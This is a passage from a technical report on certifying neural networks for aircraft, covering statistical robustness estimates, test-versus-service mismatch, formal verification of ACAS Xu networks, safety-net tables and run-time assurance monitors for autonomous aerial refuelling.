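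RoMA takes an image the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

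Fixing the acceptable probability in public before testing is a good idea, but the statistics can't support a target of 10⁻⁹. On a bell curve, that probability lies six standard deviations from the centre, while 1,000 altered copies reveal the curve's shape only out to about three. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of exact calculations on small networks, but an error of 1 percent is ten million times the target. At the 99 percent confidence they suggest, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second.

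The method also examines only images that the network already classifies correctly, so it would discard a low-sun image on which the drogue network was wrong. Its result is a probability per altered image, and converting that to a rate per hour raises all the difficulties of correlated frames. Levy and Perl present the braking case as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. They acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative", and that the certificate no longer holds if conditions change materially.

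An earlier method, *DEM* (2024) by Katz, Levy and colleagues, certifies individual outputs rather than the whole network. It runs the network on 1,000 randomly altered copies of each incoming image and counts how often the network gives the same answer. If the count meets a threshold, which is set separately for each kind of object, the system accepts the output. Otherwise, it flags the output for a human expert. Each check takes less than 0.003 seconds on a laptop.

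Katz and colleagues tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, including images altered to fool the network. Depending on the object and the network, the method caught 86 to 99 percent of the altered images and accepted 50 to 99 percent of the genuine ones. It worked best on frogs and wrongly flagged about half of the genuine cat images. They conclude that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards.

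For a drogue network, the test's larger limitation is that it left out ordinary mistakes. The team removed every unaltered photograph that the network misclassified, so the results measure only how well the method detects deliberate tampering. If low sun causes an error, the network may give the same wrong position for all 1,000 altered copies, and the method would accept that position. Autonomous refuelling also has no human expert to examine the outputs that the method flags.

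### When the test does not match real use

All these limits assume that the test conditions occur in the same proportions as in service. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another.

Suppose a team completes 3,000 refuelling attempts without a failure, 2,940 over calm water and 60 over rough seas, where whitecaps clutter the background behind the drogue. The upper limit on the overall failure probability is 1 in 1,000. But 60 clean attempts can't rule out a failure probability of 5 percent in rough seas. If the squadron then deploys to a region where half its attempts are over rough seas, the overall limit rises to about 2.5 percent, or 25 times the figure on the certificate, although neither the network nor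 the test data has changed.

Glare is harder to account for because the team may not have recorded it. Test flights tend to happen around midday in good weather. If the team didn't log the sun's position relative to the camera, it can't work out how many of the 3,000 attempts included glare or recalculate the limit for a squadron that flies at dusk.

With no trials behind an unfamiliar tanker, the data can't support an upper limit below 100 percent on the failure rate for that tanker. If such a tanker accounts for 1 attempt in 100, the upper limit on the overall failure rate can't be lower than 1 percent, however many attempts the team has made behind other tankers without a failure.

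A small experiment at NAVAIR's aircraft division in Lakehurst shows how far performance can fall on inputs outside the training range. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. Its accuracy was 100 percent on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22 percent at 90 to 120 degrees. A thousand trials without an error at 10 to 20 degrees would have supported an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the error rate, but the error rate at 90 to 120 degrees was 78 percent.

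Operating data can reveal a mismatch after the aircraft enters service, provided that operators keep counting the same kind of event. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) works through a case in which operators let a learned perception function stay engaged after larger position errors than the original design allowed. The assigned risk level does not change, but a finer measure shows the risk increasing. The paper recommends that operators keep counting violations of the original limit, because a count based on the relaxed limit would hide the drift.

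### What retraining does to earlier evidence

A test run without failures is evidence only about the version tested. If version 4.2 of the drogue network completes 3,000 attempts without a failure and the developers then retrain it on low-sun images, version 4.3 starts with no attempts of its own. It will probably be better in low sun, but it may have become worse in other conditions. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes in 1993, when they wrote that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure.

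Goodman and colleagues studied a network that would keep learning after deployment. They hoped eventually to use it for automatic deck tracking on aircraft carriers. A network can lose what it has learned when it trains on new data, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, so their system kept a test set to check for this. It replaced the working parameters only if the new ones met the safety and performance standards and the old ones either failed them or were worse. A setting determined whether a human also had to approve the change.

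Retraining helped when the digits rotated slowly but made no significant difference when they rotated quickly. Nobody labels the images that arrive in service, so the system can't measure its own accuracy. It had to use substitutes, such as the network's confidence and how closely each image resembled the training data. These correlated with accuracy in the experiments, but results on rotated digits are weak evidence that they would also do so on a carrier deck. The team left certification for later work. Current civil proposals avoid the problem by requiring a frozen network, although each planned retraining still raises the question of whether the old evidence applies.

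Repeated attempts to pass a test also weaken it. Suppose 20 successive versions each have a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and the team tests each on 3,000 fresh attempts. Any one version has a 5 percent chance of passing without a failure, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. If the team reports only the version that passed, the claim of 95 percent confidence is false. Reusing the same 3,000 attempts is no better if the developers have seen the failures and trained on them. Durand and colleagues suggest that a separate team hold the certification images and tell developers only the general characteristics of the failures, so that nobody retrains the network on the failed images.

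The team can still use some of the old evidence after retraining by replaying its recorded attempts through both versions, as long as it did not use them for training. If the new version makes no dangerous error that the old one avoided in *n* independent attempts, then retraining has added no more than about 3/*n* to the failure probability, with 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 recorded attempts, that is 1 in 1,000. However, the recordings contain only the views that the aircraft had while the old version was guiding it, and a small difference in the new version's output could steer the aircraft to a position from which the team has no images.

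## Proving properties of a neural network

A clean test run limits the failure probability only statistically, because the team tries a sample of the possible inputs. A formal proof covers all the inputs in a region at once. It has the form:

for every input *x* in region *R*, the output *f*(*x*; *θ*) lies in set *S*

A proof can show that every input in a region *R* produces an output in a set *S*. For example, *R* might be every encounter in which another aircraft is directly ahead and closing, and *S* might be every output that commands a turn. If the proof is valid, the probability of a violation inside *R* is zero no matter how often each input occurs, so the engineer doesn't need a usage profile for that region.

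Verifiers are programs that look for such proofs. A verifier may prove the statement, find a *counterexample* (an input in *R* whose output falls outside *S*), or run out of time without doing either.

### Passing an interval through two neurons

Take a network with one input *x*, two neurons *a* and *b*, and one output *y*:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network one layer at a time. Both *a* and *b* must lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The two neurons can't both reach 1, because *a* is above zero only when *x* is positive and *b* only when *x* is negative. The interval method doesn't account for this because it bounds each neuron separately.

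Splitting the input at zero fixes the problem. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is zero and *y* is at most 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is zero and *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the input *x* = 1 would have been a counterexample.

Each ReLU neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a proof about a network with *n* neurons can require checking up to 2^*n* cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers first narrow the range of values each neuron can take, then check both cases only for neurons that could still do either.

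### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the distance, direction and speed of an intruding aircraft to advise a weak turn, a strong turn or no turn ("clear of conflict"). Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, and a table about 180 times smaller still needs more than 2 gigabytes. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes.

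Engineers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of these were independent and none ended in failure, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of 2 failures in a million encounters. A network could also still give bad advice between the tested points.

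Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, also called Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties. For two of these, they proved that the advice from 42 networks is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks and timed out on four. One proof about a single network took 50 hours.

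Two properties turned out to be false. The first, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 networks. The team decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The second failure was a real mistake in one network. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network should have advised "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, contradicting the table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

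### Collisions and rounding errors

Each of the ten properties concerns one run of one network, but a collision results from a sequence of advice and the aircraft's response to it. Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to find the earlier situations that could have led there. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft obeys the advice instantly, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

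Even under these favourable assumptions, the networks allowed collisions in encounters that began with the aircraft more than 60,000 feet apart. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to ACAS Xu in general, but it shows that proving properties of single outputs may not be enough to prove the property that matters for the failure condition. Likewise, a proof that a drogue network's position estimate is always within half a metre of the true position would not prove that the aircraft reaches the basket safely.

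Rounding can also undermine a proof, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a correct answer.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to systematically find inputs that violate robustness claims a verifier had "proved". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that verifiers usually analyze an ideal, full-precision network when they should analyze the deployed one, which rounds differently. For an aircraft, the proof should therefore cover the frozen network as converted for the aircraft's processor, with a fixed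 order of operations and an allowance for rounding.

### Safety nets

Engineers who have a complete reference table can avoid most of this difficulty by adding a *safety net*, a second, smaller table that holds the correct answer for every input where the network's output differs from the reference. The aircraft's computer checks this table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published by the German Aerospace Center in August 2026, tests the idea on two simplified, open-source systems based on ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. The team ran every network on every combination of inputs in its table and stored each case where the two disagreed. It trained and tested on the same data because the networks were meant to memorise a known function.

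| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Input combinations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored, roughly | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on current avionics hardware, and both return a result in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. A poor network only makes the table of corrections larger. For VCAS, the corrections use more than 99 percent of the memory, although the team estimates that a more compact format would cut the total to about 20 MiB.

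The combined system agrees with the reference table at every grid point, so the generalisation gap that EASA asks about is zero there. An engineer could defend entering zero in a fault tree for "network departs from table". The table itself may still give bad advice, which would need its own entry. The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, or about one every 9 degrees, and the computer rounds each real bearing to the nearest one. The original tables interpolate between points instead. The proof of agreement for an earlier safety net, from 2021, covered continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one time setting.

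HCAS is also much smaller than the real system, partly because it fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. A full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion combinations, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, so its safety net would be considerably larger. The method suits functions with a few numerical inputs and a known right answer for each combination, such as performance tables or precomputed advice.

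### How far verifiers reach

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest in which verifiers have a limited time for each query to determine whether one property holds for one network. With a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools settled all 186 of the original ACAS Xu queries, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

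The overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, had these results on a selection of networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small-photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large-photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
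| Traffic-sign reader | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. The difficulty depends heavily on how far the inputs may vary, and some of the VGG16 queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The percentages are a poor guide to results on a new network, because the people who proposed the queries often removed the easy ones.

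Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track; the winner gave one. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running it through the network, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 queries about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs and the winner reported 123. The scores don't show whether all of ACT's proofs were correct, and it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

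The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An airworthiness specialist would then have to trust only the checker. This would be particularly useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent and which came second in the main track with no wrong answers.

### Why camera functions resist proof

A useful property of a drogue network would be that, for every image showing the drogue five metres ahead and half a metre to the left, the output is within ten centimetres of that position. To prove this, the verifier needs that set of images defined by a mathematical condition on pixel values. For ACAS Xu, the equivalent condition is easy to write because "intruder directly ahead" is a range of angles. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a drogue, which is also why developers can't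 give the network a complete written requirement.

Researchers have found a partial way round this. They train a second network, a *generator*, to draw images from a few numbers, and attach it to the front of the network under test. In one set of competition queries, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead of a car. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. Together the two networks form a single network with five inputs, and a verifier can check whether the estimated distance stays close to the true one. The winning tool proved 8 of these 21 properties, found counterexamples to 12 and left one open. A similar arrangement for an aircraft that taxis by camera has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 of its queries.

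These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. As with a simulator, the team would need real attempts to show how rarely the aircraft encounters other images. The team would also need a way to decide whether the generator could have produced each real image.

### What a partial proof adds to a failure probability

If an engineer has proved that no dangerous output occurs inside region *R*, then

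P(failure) = P(input outside *R*) × P(failure, given an input outside *R*)

The value of the proof therefore depends on the share of real use that *R* covers. Suppose a collision-avoidance network has a proof for all but 1 encounter in 1,000. Its failure probability can be no higher than 1 in 1,000, even with no tests. If the team then completes 3,000 independent encounters from the uncovered part without a failure, the limit falls to about 1 in a million. Random testing alone would need 3 million encounters to reach that limit. This saving holds only if the 1 in 1,000 figure from the usage profile is correct and the proved property excludes the harmful event itself.

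For a camera, *R* is usually a tiny neighbourhood around each test image. A *local robustness* proof shows that the network's answer stays the same, or nearly the same, when no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Suppose independent random noise typically shifts each pixel's brightness by 2 levels, and the proof allows 8. In a 640 by 480 image, each pixel stays within 8 levels more than 99.99 percent of the time, but all 307,200 do so together less than once in 100 million photographs. Even a second photograph of an identical scene would almost certainly fall outside *R*, so P(input outside *R*) is practically 1 and the formula gives no useful limit.

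Neighbourhoods based on physical movement can be just as small. One set of 100 competition properties concerns indoor cameras that move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of them, but an aircraft closing on a drogue at 1 metre per second moves a hundredth of a millimetre in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

Networks trained to be verifiable over larger neighbourhoods tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers of small photographs that developers trained to be easy to verify. One was right on 84 percent of test images, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stayed right on 66 percent when any pixel could change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

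A robustness proof also starts from the network's answer on the original image. If low sun has already made that answer wrong, the proof can't reveal the mistake, and neither can the statistical methods that disturb the input. Test images with known positions can reveal it, but proving more neighbourhoods doesn't increase the number of independent attempts behind those images.

Such proofs are more useful for narrow questions. An engineer can show that rounding the parameters or adding a known amount of sensor noise cannot move the output by more than a few centimetres on the tested images. Counterexamples can also reveal weak spots for retraining. Some methods calculate the exact share of the neighbourhood around an input in which the network fails. Levy and Perl describe one that repeatedly divides the neighbourhood until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It took hours on the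 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks and exceeded a 24-hour limit on slightly larger ones. The result is a failure probability, but only for random disturbances of one chosen input.

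## Run-time monitors and how they share the failure budget

If engineers can't prove or test a drogue network to the level they need, they can limit the harm from its mistakes. In *run-time assurance*, a simpler, conventionally certified monitor watches a complex function and switches to a safe action when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. The usual reference is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, which the US standards body ASTM International wrote mainly for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and approved the current one, F3269-21, in July 2021.

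### The parts of the design

ASTM describes five parts:

- The *complex function* is whatever lacks the usual assurance. It could be a neural network, an off-the-shelf autopilot or, in one of ASTM's own examples, a human pilot.
- The *input manager* checks incoming data. It rejects impossible values and tests whether independent measurements agree with each other under a known model of how the aircraft moves.
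- The *safety monitor* watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- The *recovery function* supplies a different output that keeps the aircraft safe.
- The *switch* passes on one output at a time, from whichever function the monitor selects.

Every part except the complex function needs assurance to the level that the safety assessment demands.

The design has two limits. The *predefined bounds* mark the edge of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses them, the whole arrangement has failed. The *trigger threshold* lies inside the bounds so that the recovery function can act before the aircraft reaches them.

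### One event from bad output to recovery

In this invented example, an uncrewed aircraft must never come within 15 metres of the tanker. The drogue trails far enough back that normal refuelling takes place more than 19 metres away. The complex function consists of the drogue network and the guidance that follows it. A separate sensor measures the range to the tanker.

1. Low sun makes the network place the drogue five metres too far forward. The guidance flies past the real drogue, closing on the tanker at 1.5 metres per second.
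2. The input manager receives a range of 19 metres. It confirms that the reading is recent, possible and consistent with earlier readings and the aircraft's measured motion.
3. The monitor works out how much room a retreat needs. The equipment takes half a second to respond, during which the aircraft covers 0.75 metres. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared takes another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres. Adding those 3 metres and a 1-metre margin to the 15-metre bound gives a threshold of 19 metres, which the aircraft has just reached.
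4. The monitor selects the retreat, and the switch disconnects the guidance.
5. The recovery function brakes. The aircraft stops closing at 16 metres and backs away.

At 3 metres per second, the retreat would need 10.5 metres and the threshold would be 26.5 metres. ASTM allows thresholds that change during flight and requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

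The monitor may later return control to the complex function. Here that would be unwise because the sun hasn't moved, so the network would probably make the same mistake. ASTM advises designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes *latched* designs, which stay in recovery until they meet a separate release condition, such as the end of the refuelling attempt.

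ASTM permits the arrangement to operate only within its *coverage*, the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can also keep the aircraft safe. If the range sensor works at distances up to 100 metres but the retreat works only at closing speeds up to 3 metres per second, an approach at 4 metres per second is outside the coverage, because the monitor would detect the danger too late for the retreat to prevent it.

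### From the simplex architecture to small aircraft

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the *simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-verified one takes over if the first misbehaves. In 2001 Lui Sha described this in an aerospace setting as using "simplicity to control complexity".

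An autopilot could prevent many small-aircraft accidents in which pilots lose control, but installing even a simple one in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, according to Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*. To lower the cost, the team, from a university, the FAA, NASA and the Air Force, proposed pairing a cheap, uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor. If the autopilot headed towards an unsafe condition, the monitor would disconnect it early enough for the pilot to recover. An aircraft that refuels with no human in or on the loop has no pilot to take over, so its recovery function must be automatic and, like the monitor, certified.

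### The failure budget

The monitor and the learned component share the allowed probability of harm:

P(harm) = P(component dangerously wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that it is wrong) + P(harm caused by the monitor or recovery)

The added term includes retreats that fail after a correct alarm and unnecessary retreats that cause a collision.

Take the illustrative case of ten wrong images in a row, in the version where errors last for a whole attempt. The network is dangerously wrong on 1 attempt in 1,000, and the target is at most one harmful event per million attempts. If the monitor and recovery cause no harm themselves, the monitor may miss at most 1 dangerous error in 1,000:

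10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per attempt

By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 independent dangerous errors with none missed. Waiting for the network to make those errors naturally would take about 3 million attempts, as many as testing the complete system directly. The monitor reduces testing only if the team can produce errors on purpose, for example by feeding false positions to the guidance or replaying images that defeat the network. Those errors must also resemble the ones that occur in service. Sudden two-metre jumps are easy to create and catch, but the monitor might miss a slow drift.

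The monitor and recovery will also cause some harm. Suppose the monitor triggers a retreat on 1 attempt in 20, and 1 retreat in 100,000 ends in a collision. That contributes 5 × 10⁻⁷ per attempt, half the target. The monitor may then miss only 1 dangerous error in 2,000, and the test needs 6,000 errors instead of 3,000. The network's error rate is also an estimate. If the team has separate 95 percent upper limits for the network and the monitor, it can guarantee only 90 percent confidence that both hold.

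The words "given that it is wrong" matter because the same conditions can make both devices fail. Suppose the network's errors all occur in low sun, which affects 1 attempt in 100, and a camera-based monitor is blind on half of those attempts but works perfectly otherwise. The monitor is then blind on 1 attempt in 200. An engineer who multiplied the network's error rate of 1/1,000 by 1/200 would get a probability of harm of 5 × 10⁻⁶. But the monitor misses half of the network's errors, so the true probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

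Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way round this problem when one channel is so simple that its design may be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, give the resulting limit:

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is not perfect)

In the formula, a perfect monitor misses no errors and an imperfect one misses all of them, which is the worst case. If the network is wrong on 1 attempt in 1,000 and engineers see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor's design has any fault, the limit is again one in a million. The second probability is a degree of belief based on analysis of the design. A value that low could be credible for a short program that compares range and speed with a threshold, but not for a second neural network. The range sensor can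 also break, so its failures need their own entry in the fault tree.

### Lowering the severity class

A monitor that confines the aircraft can also make the consequences of the network's mistakes less severe. A wrong drogue position could otherwise cause a collision, which is catastrophic, but with the monitor the aircraft normally retreats and misses the refuelling. If it has enough fuel to reach a runway, engineers might class that outcome as minor, for which the FAA's limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. At one attempt per hour, a network that is wrong on 1 attempt in 1,000 would just meet that limit.

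The collision is still a catastrophic failure condition, but preventing it now depends on the monitor, its sensors, the switch and the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues state that if the complex function would have needed level A, the parts that bound it need level A too. This design helps because engineers can analyse a range limit and a braking command far more easily than a network with millions of parameters.

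Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examine how much this can relax the requirements on a learned component. Under current civil practice, a level A monitor and backup can allow the complex function to drop to level C. That could bring a drogue network within reach of the draft standards for learned components, which stop at level C. But Fenn and colleagues list three conditions:

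- The learned function must still reach at least level C, and designers may claim the reduction only once in the whole design.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think designers could meet the independence condition by isolating the monitor, but are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two. If the monitor relies on images that the network's software has processed, that software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor.

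The US military's airworthiness criteria raise a similar problem. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) compared Sections 14 and 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C with an abstract design in which a filter corrects a neural network's unsafe commands as little as possible. It found that engineers could not practicably meet two of the criteria by verifying the network itself. One concerns software's contribution to hazards, and the other concerns the plan for verifying every function. For both, the paper proposes a structured argument, backed by mathematics, simulation and expert review, that the filter allows only safe commands. For hazards, the argument covers only those that the filter's constraints rule out, so it provides no evidence about hose strikes if nobody wrote a constraint against them.

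ASTM wants developers to be able to update the complex function without reopening much of the certification. This is reasonable if the monitor keeps the aircraft safe whatever the network commands, but risky if the safety case depends on the network's error rate, because retraining could raise that rate. If it rose from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100, harm from errors the monitor misses would be ten times as likely with the same monitor. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

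### Other arrangements

Fenn and colleagues compare several architectural patterns, or standard ways of combining trusted and untrusted parts:

| Pattern | How it works | Main difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The component works alone | It has to meet the whole safety requirement |
| Active monitor | A monitor disconnects or flags bad output | The aircraft loses the function |
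| Backup | The component reports its own failure and a backup takes over | Networks are poor at recognising their own errors |
| Run-time assurance | A monitor switches to an assured alternative | The monitor has to recognise every dangerous failure |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an uncertain output | A network can be wrong and report little uncertainty |
| Function modification | Assured code adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around an obstacle | There is no box to enlarge if the network misses the obstacle |
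| Input partitioning | Another method handles inputs on which the network performs poorly | Engineers have to identify those inputs beforehand |

Run-time assurance is the most promising option for the drogue network because it can work without an estimate of the network's uncertainty or a list of difficult images. Value overriding would be a poor choice because no single drogue position is safe to assume on every approach.

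### Shared sensors and undetectable errors

A monitor that uses the network's camera may fail when the network does. The obvious remedy is a different kind of sensor. However, Fenn and colleagues cite critics who expect the main system's sensing to be better than the monitor's, so a monitor with its own cheaper sensor may be less able to judge the situation.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing aircraft whose network estimates the position of the runway centreline from camera images. Three monitors make their own estimates, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors respectively. The monitors aren't fully independent. The image-based estimate can reset the satellite-based position, and the inertial monitor starts from one of the other two estimates, so an image-processing error could spread to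 all three.

Writing a rule that recognises a wrong drogue position is harder still. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors that are simpler to verify than the network. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors that detect unfamiliar images are themselves learned components. A monitor that checks for operation outside the design domain works only if engineers have described that domain completely. The network can also fail on an image that looks ordinary.

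The best reply is to monitor the aircraft instead of the image. The range monitor in the example doesn't need the drogue's position. It only checks whether the aircraft is too close to the tanker. A refuelling corridor works the same way by confining the aircraft to a safe space behind the tanker, but it cannot prevent harm inside that space, such as the probe striking the rim of the basket. Engineers therefore have to identify the hazards before they choose the limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies a formal hazard analysis to a neural autopilot for formation flight, with monitors for collision avoidance and for a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross.

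### When no safe action remains

Run-time assurance depends on the system still being able to reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything, but braking can't prevent the crash. A monitor that checked only for contact with the wall would classify the car as safe.

They recommend acting while a complete escape is still available. The monitor can calculate the safe region in advance or simulate the escape repeatedly during the flight. Each escape has to end in a condition the vehicle can maintain, such as a stop for a car or a safe circling path for an aeroplane. A refuelling aircraft could drop back and circle, but only while its fuel lasts. Designers would also have to show that the aircraft can disconnect safely if the alarm comes when the probe is already in the basket.

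### False alarms and harmful recoveries

Moving the trigger threshold farther from the tanker leaves more room for the recovery but causes more unnecessary retreats. In the budget example, the monitor triggers a retreat on 50 of every 1,000 attempts, but the network is dangerously wrong on only one, so about 49 of every 50 alarms are false. Each retreat takes time, burns fuel and adds a small risk of collision.

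The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in 2014. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take in an escape maneuver and, if that path would soon meet the terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, avoiding interference with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. One test pilot warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

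To choose the threshold, the Air Force had pilots in a 1995 study dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Engineers then set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. They count an activation as nuisance-free if less than that remains before recovery becomes impossible.

Auto GCAS also has to detect its own failures, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Its requirements forbid an automatic recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could be more dangerous than doing nothing. A refuelling monitor therefore needs its own recovery manoeuvre.

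In Cofer's taxiing system, the monitors can command the aircraft to slow down before commanding a halt, which makes false alarms less disruptive. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller could do the job, because the extra equipment adds cost, testing and new ways to fail.

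### Results from flights and demonstrations

Hook and colleagues report early tests on a small drone whose autopilot received deliberately unreliable position data. The monitor handed control to a human pilot when it detected a sudden change in position. Handovers happened several times per flight and became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The tests showed that switching was feasible, but the team does not report how often the monitor missed errors.

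Collins Aerospace tested its taxiing system with deliberately badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and then had to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In 2023 slides, Cofer describes a later demonstration with a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as an intruder. Software predicted the results of a neural network's avoidance plan and a conventional backup plan, then selected one. The cases included an intentionally defective network. Deliberate defects are a good way to produce errors for testing monitors, but Cofer doesn't report how many dangerous errors occurred or how many the monitors missed.

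NASA has also flown drones with run-time assurance that works independently of the unassured autopilot. The system described by Ancel (2024) assesses risk during flight and can carry out a contingency action automatically or through a pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) combines neural controllers with run-time assurance on drones that stand in for spacecraft.

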